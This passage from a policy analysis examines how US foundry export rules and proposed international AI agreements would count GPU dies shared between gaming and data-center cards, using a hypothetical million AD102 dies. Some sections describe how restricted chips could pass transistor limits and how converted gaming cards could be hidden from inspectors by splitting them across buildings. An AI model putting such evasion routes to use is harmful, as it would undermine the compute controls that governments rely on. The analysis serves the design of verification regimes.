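The limit sorts dies by transistor count, which has little to do with whether they are used for gaming or AI. GB205, the die in a mid-range gaming card, is over the current limit, while GA102 is under it, even when used in the A40 data-center card. GA102 is slightly larger in area than AD102 but has far fewer transistors, because Samsung's older process packs them less densely. Outside graphics, Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion transistors, about as many as GB202.

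BIS can't separate the L4 data-center card from the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card by changing the limit, because both contain the same die, AD104. That die will meet the limit in 2029, whichever card it is for.

### NVIDIA classifies its own dies

TSMC doesn't need to count AD102's transistors, because NVIDIA is an approved designer. A data sheet or other statement from NVIDIA is enough if it gives the chip's TPP and performance density and indicates that the chip is not in the upper level.

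However, those two numbers may not settle the question for a shared die. Because of the data-center test, an AD104 die is in the upper level when sold as an L4 but not when sold as the faster RTX 4070 Ti. If TSMC ships the wafer to another company for fusing, NVIDIA can only state what it plans to do with the dies.

The rule has no procedure for dividing one wafer between two classifications. NVIDIA could avoid the problem by treating every AD104 die as controlled until it becomes a product. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing covers upper-level chips from approved designers when the chips go to private companies for development, production or storage. It excludes companies that are located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose parent is. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this exception in November 2026.

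TSMC can therefore send a die that is undisputedly for AI to a packaging company in Taiwan without applying for a licence each time. This is convenient for NVIDIA and gives it little reason to tell TSMC how many dies will go into gaming cards.

### Does the rule do its own job?

BIS wrote the rule to stop unknown or dishonest designers from ordering AI chips under false descriptions. For that purpose, it matters little that the limit doesn't distinguish gaming dies from AI dies. A foundry knows which process it used and can learn the transistor count from the packaging company, so it doesn't have to guess what a customer will do with the chip.

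The Sophgo order would have been much harder to place under the 2025 rule. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer. TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to package the chip and vouch for the transistor count. Huawei needed the dies unpackaged for its own processors, and shipping them that way would have required a licence.

The rule also imposes a fairly small burden, because companies in Taiwan and the listed countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. BIS expected only 375 extra licence applications a year. Requiring foundries to establish the final use of every die would be far more burdensome, and for shared dies they would probably have to guess.

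The rule is weakest for chips below the transistor limit. BIS considers such a chip "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, which seems too confident. GB206, the die in the RTX 5060 Ti gaming card, has only 21.9 billion transistors. NVIDIA rates that card at 759 AI TOPS, which gives a TPP of 1,518 and a density of about 8.4. A 6% faster version would be in the upper level if it were sold for data centers.

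A designer could therefore get a restricted AI chip past the transistor limit. Each chip would do only about a tenth as much arithmetic as an H100, so the buyer would need many of them, but 2 million such dies would still be a serious leak.

### Changes in 2026

BIS closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that foundries can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption for designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in the five countries, including Singapore, for which the rule added a licence requirement. The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in any of these countries. Foundries can overcome the presumption for these designers only if the designer is approved or authorised.

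According to 이, the rule aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering chips just below the limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. It also burdens honest small designers. A Singapore start-up with a modest phone chip can apply to BIS for approval, but the 2025 criteria bar companies headquartered in China from applying, so their foundries may need a licence even for chips unrelated to AI.

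The easier "authorised" status will soon also become temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to restrict it from 13 April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will have the status only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS estimated the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

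### What the foundry reports would add to a count

Foundries already send BIS quarterly reports on the upper-level chips they make for authorised designers, including chips they have to presume are upper-level. For each designer, a report gives:

- its name, address and contact person
- product names, with model numbers if the foundry knows them
- the number of chips the foundry sold to it that quarter
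- a vetting form about the company

The form is good at finding suspicious customers. Its questions cover whether the designer lacks a website, has a parent in an arms-embargoed country, is ordering more than a company of its size should need, or is paying above the market price. None of them covers how many chips will go into gaming cards.

The bigger problem for a worldwide count is that foundries don't have to report chips they make for approved designers. This excludes chips made for NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, and therefore most of the world's AI accelerators. The reports also cover fewer designers as BIS approves more of them. Unless BIS extends the deadline again, by the second half of 2027 the reports will cover only designers that recently applied for approval.

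BIS could change this without creating a new system. It says it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers that raise national security concerns, and companies applying for approval must already keep records and accept on-site reviews. Extending the reports to NVIDIA would give BIS a quarterly count of AD102 or GB202 dies from TSMC, but not how many were for gaming cards and how many for AI accelerators.

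## How proposed AI agreements would count shared dies

BIS collects foundry reports to enforce U.S. export rules. Researchers have also proposed international agreements under which inspectors would count AI chips worldwide, often starting at the foundry. Most of these proposals exclude gaming cards, but they define the chips they cover by finished product, cluster size or memory type. A foundry can't tell from any of these definitions how to record an AD102 die. Counting rules based on these ideas give totals ranging from zero to a million for the same million dies.

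### Proposals that leave gaming cards out

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposes that governments monitor "ML chips" (machine learning chips), which he defines as specialised accelerators with fast links to other chips. He names the RTX 4090 as a consumer GPU that falls outside this definition. He exempts such GPUs partly because their slow links made large training runs inefficient, and partly because policing people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit accepts that the exempt chips, together with older chips that governments can't find, limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect.

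The definition easily separates the RTX 4090, which Shavit lists with a link speed of 64 GB/s, from the H100, at 900 GB/s. It works less well for other products that use the RTX 4090's AD102 die, such as the L40 and L40S data-center cards. These have no NVLink and use the same kind of PCIe connection as the gaming card, so a definition based on links would exempt them, but one based on the market NVIDIA sells them in would not. Shavit does not discuss dies used in both gaming and data-center cards.

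The proposed count would start with monitoring of the production lines. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient training chips. Each company that handled the wafers and dies would then record receiving them and passing them on, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that disappeared. A directory would link each finished chip's identification number to its owner. This could work from start to finish for the H100, but most AD102 dies become gaming cards, and someone would have to remove them from the records at that point. The proposal doesn't explain who would do this or what proof they would need.

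Shavit also considers what to do if rule-breakers learn to train large models on consumer chips. Governments could look for the data centers, regulate the fast network switches that connect the cards, or retrofit consumer chips with a processor that monitors them. The later MEPipe tests, in which 64 RTX 4090s matched 32 A100s, make these options more relevant than they were in 2023.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-center-grade chips aimed at AI. It discusses an international chip registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer and each chip would carry a unique identifier. It recommends excluding consumer hardware as far as possible, because tracking it could expose private activity, concentrate power and slow economic growth.

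How far a proposed chip registry could exempt small buyers is left open, but it might be limited to particular chips or to large volumes. A volume limit would suit shared dies better than a list of chips, since it could exclude someone buying one RTX 4090 and include a laboratory buying 500. The proposal would cover only AI chips because they are "a small, distinct, difficult-to-produce, and expensive subset" of all chips. AD102, the die in the RTX 4090, is difficult to produce, but it isn't distinct, because it is used in both gaming cards and AI accelerators.

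Aarne and Petrie list three ways to treat powerful consumer chips: exempt them, register them, or ban their sale to consumers. Their argument for an exemption is that intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would quickly notice a state or large company using such chips on a large scale. If necessary, inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their chips had gone to ordinary consumers. The Financial Times' report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs for AI partly supports this view, because the purchases did come to light, though only after the companies had made them.

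More recent proposals mostly keep the same focus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include tracking chip production and three inspecting chip factories. The paper's own analysis excludes consumer GPUs and leaves to later research whether those chips could be used to break an agreement.

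*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry to which foundries and other suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales, with regular and surprise audits. Its first step is to define a high-performance AI chip. For a shared die, this is the hardest part, and it can't be done from a foundry's production figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a chain of custody, in which companies document how they store and transfer components. The parties to an agreement could use those documents to trace an AD102 die to the board maker, but they would still have to decide whether to keep tracking it once it was in a gaming card.

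*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that inspectors have already found the vast majority of AI chips, and leaves coverage to other work. One method it describes is to check that nobody is using a capable model for forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, this method gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor virtually every relevant cluster. Even a modest number of uncounted gaming cards could therefore undermine it.

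### A limit on clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines AI chips to include any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, whatever its original market. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the agreement would regulate groups of chips by their total capacity.

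A group of chips becomes a "covered chip cluster" if it exceeds the capacity of 16 H100s in either computing speed (a combined TPP of 253,184) or memory (1,280 GB). Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Countries would have to declare covered clusters and open them to inspection. The next table shows how many cards of each type would exceed the two limits.

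| Card | H100-equivalents per card | Cards to exceed the speed limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 0.37 | 44 | 27 |
| L40 | 0.18 | 88 | 27 |
| L40S | 0.37 | 44 | 27 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 0.30 at most | At least 53 | 16 |

This definition handles shared dies better than one based on the market a card is sold in, because a converted RTX 4090 and an unconverted one count the same. The memory limit also covers cards that NVIDIA has slowed down. For example, Sun and colleagues' cluster of 64 RTX 4090s trains only about as fast as 11 H100s, but it would be covered because it has 1,536 GB of memory.

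Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to spare hobbyists, noting that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that few individuals own that many. But 48 RTX 4090s also reach the limit, and they cost about $77,000 at launch prices. That is far more than a gamer would spend, but a small company or a university department could afford it.

Under the draft, countries would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. If officials applied this threshold to each order, three RTX 4090s would just exceed it, but a single gaming card would not.

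The rules on chip production fit shared dies less well. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until it was installed in a declared cluster. But the draft lets people keep smaller groups of chips outside declared facilities, which is where nearly all gaming cards would be. To recognise AI chips in production, Scher and colleagues suggest looking for large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix-multiplication units, among other features. AD102 has the matrix-multiplication units but not the HBM. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex that negotiators would write later.

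If that annex classed AD102 as an AI chip, a factory that couldn't track its AD102 dies would have to stop making them. Exports to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused, and the die could fall under an annual production limit. Owners could not salvage parts from a broken RTX 4090 without permission, which would make work like that of the Chinese repair shops illegal. If AD102 did not count, the production records would omit every L40 and L40S along with the gaming cards.

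The limit would also have to fall if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability drops threefold each year. At that rate, one RTX 4090 could do in about three and a half years what takes 16 H100s today. They propose restricting AI research partly to prevent this, because they doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

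Other proposals set much higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require licences for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* for those above 10¹⁸. The lower limit equals about 300 RTX 4090s at their peak 16-bit speed, or about 600 if the agreement counted them at half that speed, as applies in most training. The higher limit equals about 3,000 or 6,000. Negotiators would need to specify both the number format and the precision of the running total, or two countries could calculate speeds that differ by a factor of two for the same gaming cards.

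### A hypothetical count of one million dies

Suppose a foundry reports 1,000,000 AD102 dies, all usable. In this invented example, 700,000 go into gaming cards, 200,000 into workstation cards and 100,000 into data-center cards. Buyers later move 5% of the gaming cards, or 35,000, to AI work. Assume for now that every data-center card is used for AI work.

The true number of AI accelerators is 100,000 + 35,000 = 135,000 if no workstation cards do AI work, and 235,000 if half of them do. The table compares four counting rules with these totals.

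| What the agreement counts | Count | Error if the true total is 135,000 | Error if the true total is 235,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dies | 1,000,000 | 865,000 too many, none missed | 765,000 too many, none missed |
| Only dies packaged with HBM | 0 | None too many, 135,000 missed | None too many, 235,000 missed |
| Only products sold for data centers | 100,000 | None too many, 35,000 missed | None too many, 135,000 missed |
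| Final products, with every card registered and tracked | 135,000 to 235,000 | None | None if owners report AI use of workstation cards, otherwise 100,000 missed |

Counting all dies gives a total that is 7.4 times too high in one case and 4.3 times too high in the other. But this rule misses no AI accelerators, and it is the only one here that the foundry could apply without help from another company.

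The HBM rule misses every AD102, but its error is smaller as a share of all accelerators, including the HBM ones it was meant for. If the foundry had also made a million H100 dies, the rule would miss 135,000 of 1,135,000 accelerators, or 12%. It would miss less than 5% of their combined peak 8-bit speed, even if all the AD102 data-center cards were L40S models. That error might be acceptable in an agreement that covers only the very largest training clusters.

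Counting only products sold for data centers gives a total that is 26% too low if no workstation cards do AI work, and 57% too low if half of them do. In the second case, the count misses 100,000 workstation cards and 35,000 converted gaming cards. Adding all 200,000 workstation cards would bring the total to 300,000, which still leaves out the converted cards and wrongly includes 100,000 workstation cards if half do AI work, or 200,000 if none do.

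A count by product can also be nearly right by accident. If a quarter of the data-center cards rendered graphics instead of running AI models, and no workstation cards did AI work, the true total would be 110,000, and the rule's count of 100,000 would be 9% too low. But it would wrongly include 25,000 data-center cards used for graphics and miss 35,000 converted gaming cards, so inspectors would have 60,000 cards in the wrong category.

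Registration and tracking can produce the right count, but only if each change of use is recorded. A workshop that converts a card, or a smuggler who exports one, has good reason not to report it. If nobody reported the 35,000 conversions, the tracking rule would give the same 100,000 as counting data-center sales but would cost far more. Finding the conversions would require tracking 700,000 gaming cards, 20 for each one converted. Workstation cards are even harder to track, because an owner can start running AI models on a card without moving or selling it.

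The number of cards is also an imperfect measure of what an agreement would miss. If the data-center cards were all L40S models, the converted gaming cards would make up 26% of the accelerators but only 14% of the total peak training speed, because the RTX 4090 has about half the L40S's peak training speed. If the data-center cards were all L40 models, the gaming cards' share of training speed would be 24%.

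### What NVIDIA's revenue can show

An inspector without access to NVIDIA's internal records might try to work out the split from published sales. At the retail prices given earlier, the million dies in the example would bring in about $3.7 billion:

| Market | Share of dies | Revenue at retail | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 70% | $1.12 billion | 30% |
| Workstation | 20% | $1.36 billion | 37% |
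| Data center | 10% | $1.23 billion | 33% |

NVIDIA publishes revenue for whole markets, which include many other dies, so these figures don't show how many AD102 cards it sold in each. Calculating that would take the revenue from AD102 alone in each market, divided by the average price. If NVIDIA sold the 100,000 data-center cards evenly over a year, they would add about $0.3 billion a quarter. That is a third of one percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, too little for an outsider to pick out.

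Prices add another uncertainty, because even a correct revenue figure could leave the number of cards uncertain by a factor of two. NVIDIA earned $7.2 billion outside data centers in that quarter. If all of it had come from RTX 5090s, that would mean 3.6 million cards if NVIDIA had received the full $1,999 launch price for each, or 7.2 million if it had received only $1,000 for the parts it supplied to board makers. The real number of RTX 5090s must be much lower, since this revenue also covers cheaper gaming cards, workstation cards and products for cars.

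Revenue is still useful for spotting large changes, such as the orders for the RTX PRO 5500.

### What the Steam survey can show

Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, publishes a monthly hardware survey of its users that gives the share of surveyed PCs with each graphics card. Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU* reported the RTX 4090 in 0.96% of them. Tech4Gamers' *Steam Hardware Survey Records First-Ever Appearance of AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs* put the RTX 5090's share at 0.6% in December 2025.

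Converting a share in the Steam survey into a number of cards requires knowing how many PCs run Steam. If 100 million do, 0.96% means 960,000 RTX 4090s, and if 150 million do, it means 1.44 million. The survey can give a rough idea of how many high-end cards are in gaming PCs. A card in an AI server normally wouldn't appear, so in principle the difference between cards sold and cards on Steam could reveal diversion. However, NVIDIA does not publish the number of cards sold, and some owners use their cards for work without installing Steam.

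The survey is far too noisy to reveal the diversion in the example. With 100 million PCs, moving 35,000 of 700,000 gaming cards to AI servers would lower their share by 0.035 percentage points, from 0.70% to 0.665%. The RTX 5090's share rose by 0.24 points in December 2025. In February 2026 the RTX 5070's share jumped by 6.55 points, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme* (2026). That would have meant more than 6 million extra cards in a month, so it probably reflects a change in who answered the survey. Digital Foundry's *AMD Radeon Reaches 19.1% Steam Hardware Survey Share in May 2026* (2026) attributed a spike in NVIDIA's share to heavier PC use around Chinese New Year.

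The Steam Hardware Survey also leaves out some cards. Tom's Hardware's *Linux usage hits an all-time high in Steam Hardware Survey* noted that AMD's newest cards still had no separate entries nine months after launch, and called the survey less than a rigorous examination of the market. When the RX 9070 appeared, the better-selling RX 9070 XT did not. A low figure for a card might therefore be a reporting fault.

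The survey's categories also don't match dies, although it does list the RTX 4090 Laptop, which uses the smaller AD103 die, separately from the desktop card. Grouping by memory doesn't help much. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports that the share of PCs with 24 GB of graphics memory rose by 0.25 points in July 2026, but that category includes the older RTX 3090 as well as the RTX 4090.

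### What Epoch AI's estimates can show

Epoch AI estimates sales of the "flagship AI chips" from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For NVIDIA and AMD, it divides reported revenue among chip models. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in the NVIDIA figures, because NVIDIA has also disclosed some shipments of its main data-center accelerators. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit speed.

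These estimates are the best public guide to the total, but they are based on what companies sell as AI hardware. NVIDIA records a converted RTX 4090 as a gaming sale, so the estimates would not include it. By the same measure, a million RTX 4090s would add about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of the 15 million total. If a twentieth of them were used for AI, those cards would add about 0.1%, much less than the uncertainty in the total.

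The L40S raises a different problem, because its revenue does count as data-center revenue. If an estimate mistakenly assigned that revenue to H100s, it would count 100,000 L40S cards as about 38,000 H100s at 2023 retail prices. The cards' combined peak speed equals that of about 37,000 H100s, so the estimate of total capacity would be almost right, but the chip count would be too low by more than 60,000.

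Epoch AI also estimates how many advanced wafers and how much CoWoS packaging and HBM the main AI chip designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025. The packaging and memory figures are a good check on a count of HBM accelerators, but not on a count of AD102 dies, which use neither. The wafer figures cover TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, including the 5-nanometre variant NVIDIA uses for AD102. Subtracting the wafers used for AI accelerators from the total would not isolate gaming dies, because phone and laptop processors are made on the same processes.

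Even together, these sources would not be enough to distinguish the two cases in the example. NVIDIA's revenue might show that it had sold about $1.4 billion worth of workstation cards, but not whether half of them were running AI models. The Steam survey and Epoch AI's chip estimates would not show that either. Choosing between 135,000 and 235,000 would require customer records or a survey of workstation owners.

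### What overcounting costs

Counting too many chips would mostly burden gamers and graphics card makers. A gamer might have to register a card, report selling it and explain what happened if it broke. Makers would have to keep records for hundreds of thousands of cards that nobody uses for AI, and could lose export markets or reach a production limit sooner.

Overcounting also creates false alarms. If owners lost, scrapped or sold 2% of the 700,000 gaming cards each year without updating the register, 14,000 cards would be unaccounted for. An inspector looking for the 35,000 converted cards would have trouble telling them apart from cards whose owners had just failed to update the register.

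Inspections would become more intrusive too. Shavit proposes that inspectors check a random sample of the chips in the directory for evidence of a forbidden training run. Simplifying his formula, a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip requires:

Chips to inspect ≈ 2.3 × chips in the directory ÷ chips that hold evidence of the run

His figures include a run of about 10²⁵ operations that occupies some 3,800 H100s for a month. To catch it, inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or about 7,700 from a stock of a million. Shavit suggests that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the extra staff would be affordable. But if the larger stock were the million AD102 dies in the example, about 5,400 of the annual checks would be on gaming cards, most of them in people's homes. (AD102 cards are slower than H100s, so the run would involve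 more of them and the real number of checks would be lower.)

### What undercounting costs

If the count misses some chips, their owner has a hidden reserve, and the other parties to the agreement bear the risk. How much that reserve matters depends heavily on what the agreement forbids. The next table shows how long the 35,000 converted cards would take to reach the training limits in four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The times are based on 116 trillion operations per second per card, the speed that Sun and colleagues measured on 64 cards.

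| Prohibited training run | Proposal | Time on 35,000 RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's draft agreement | About 3 days |
| Above 10²⁵ operations | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | About 4 weeks |
| Above 10²⁷ operations | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | Nearly 8 years |

A cluster of 35,000 cards would probably be less efficient than one of 64, so the real times would be longer. Even at a quarter of the speed, they could pass MIRI's limit in less than two weeks. Missing the cards would be a serious failure under that agreement but a minor one under the two agreements with the highest limit.

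Inspectors' chances of finding the cards some other way depend on how the owner spreads them out. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, are mostly detectable if the owner isn't hiding them. The 35,000 cards would draw up to 16 MW in one building, not counting cooling, and would probably stand out on satellite images. If the owner divided them among 35 buildings to run finished models, each building would draw less than half a megawatt and look much like an ordinary commercial electricity customer.

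Gaming cards also weaken an estimate of the largest possible hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and they think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These figures cover only AI chips, so the largest possible hidden cluster would be bigger if someone could secretly assemble gaming cards as well.

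The 5% in the example might also rise if an agreement made registered accelerators scarce or expensive, because more buyers would turn to exempt cards. At 20%, 140,000 gaming cards would be doing AI work instead of 35,000, but a count of data-center products would still be 100,000. Counting every die would become less inaccurate, because more of the dies would be doing AI work.

Random checks would cost much less than tracking every card. If 5% of the gaming cards had gone to AI buyers, checking 59 cards at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking about 1,800 would allow an estimate of the share to within one percentage point, or between roughly 28,000 and 42,000 conversions. This only works if inspectors can find out where each sampled card is now. Aarne and Petrie's version checks distributors' sales documents, which would reveal a bulk sale to an AI company but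 not a card that a gamer bought and a workshop converted a year later.
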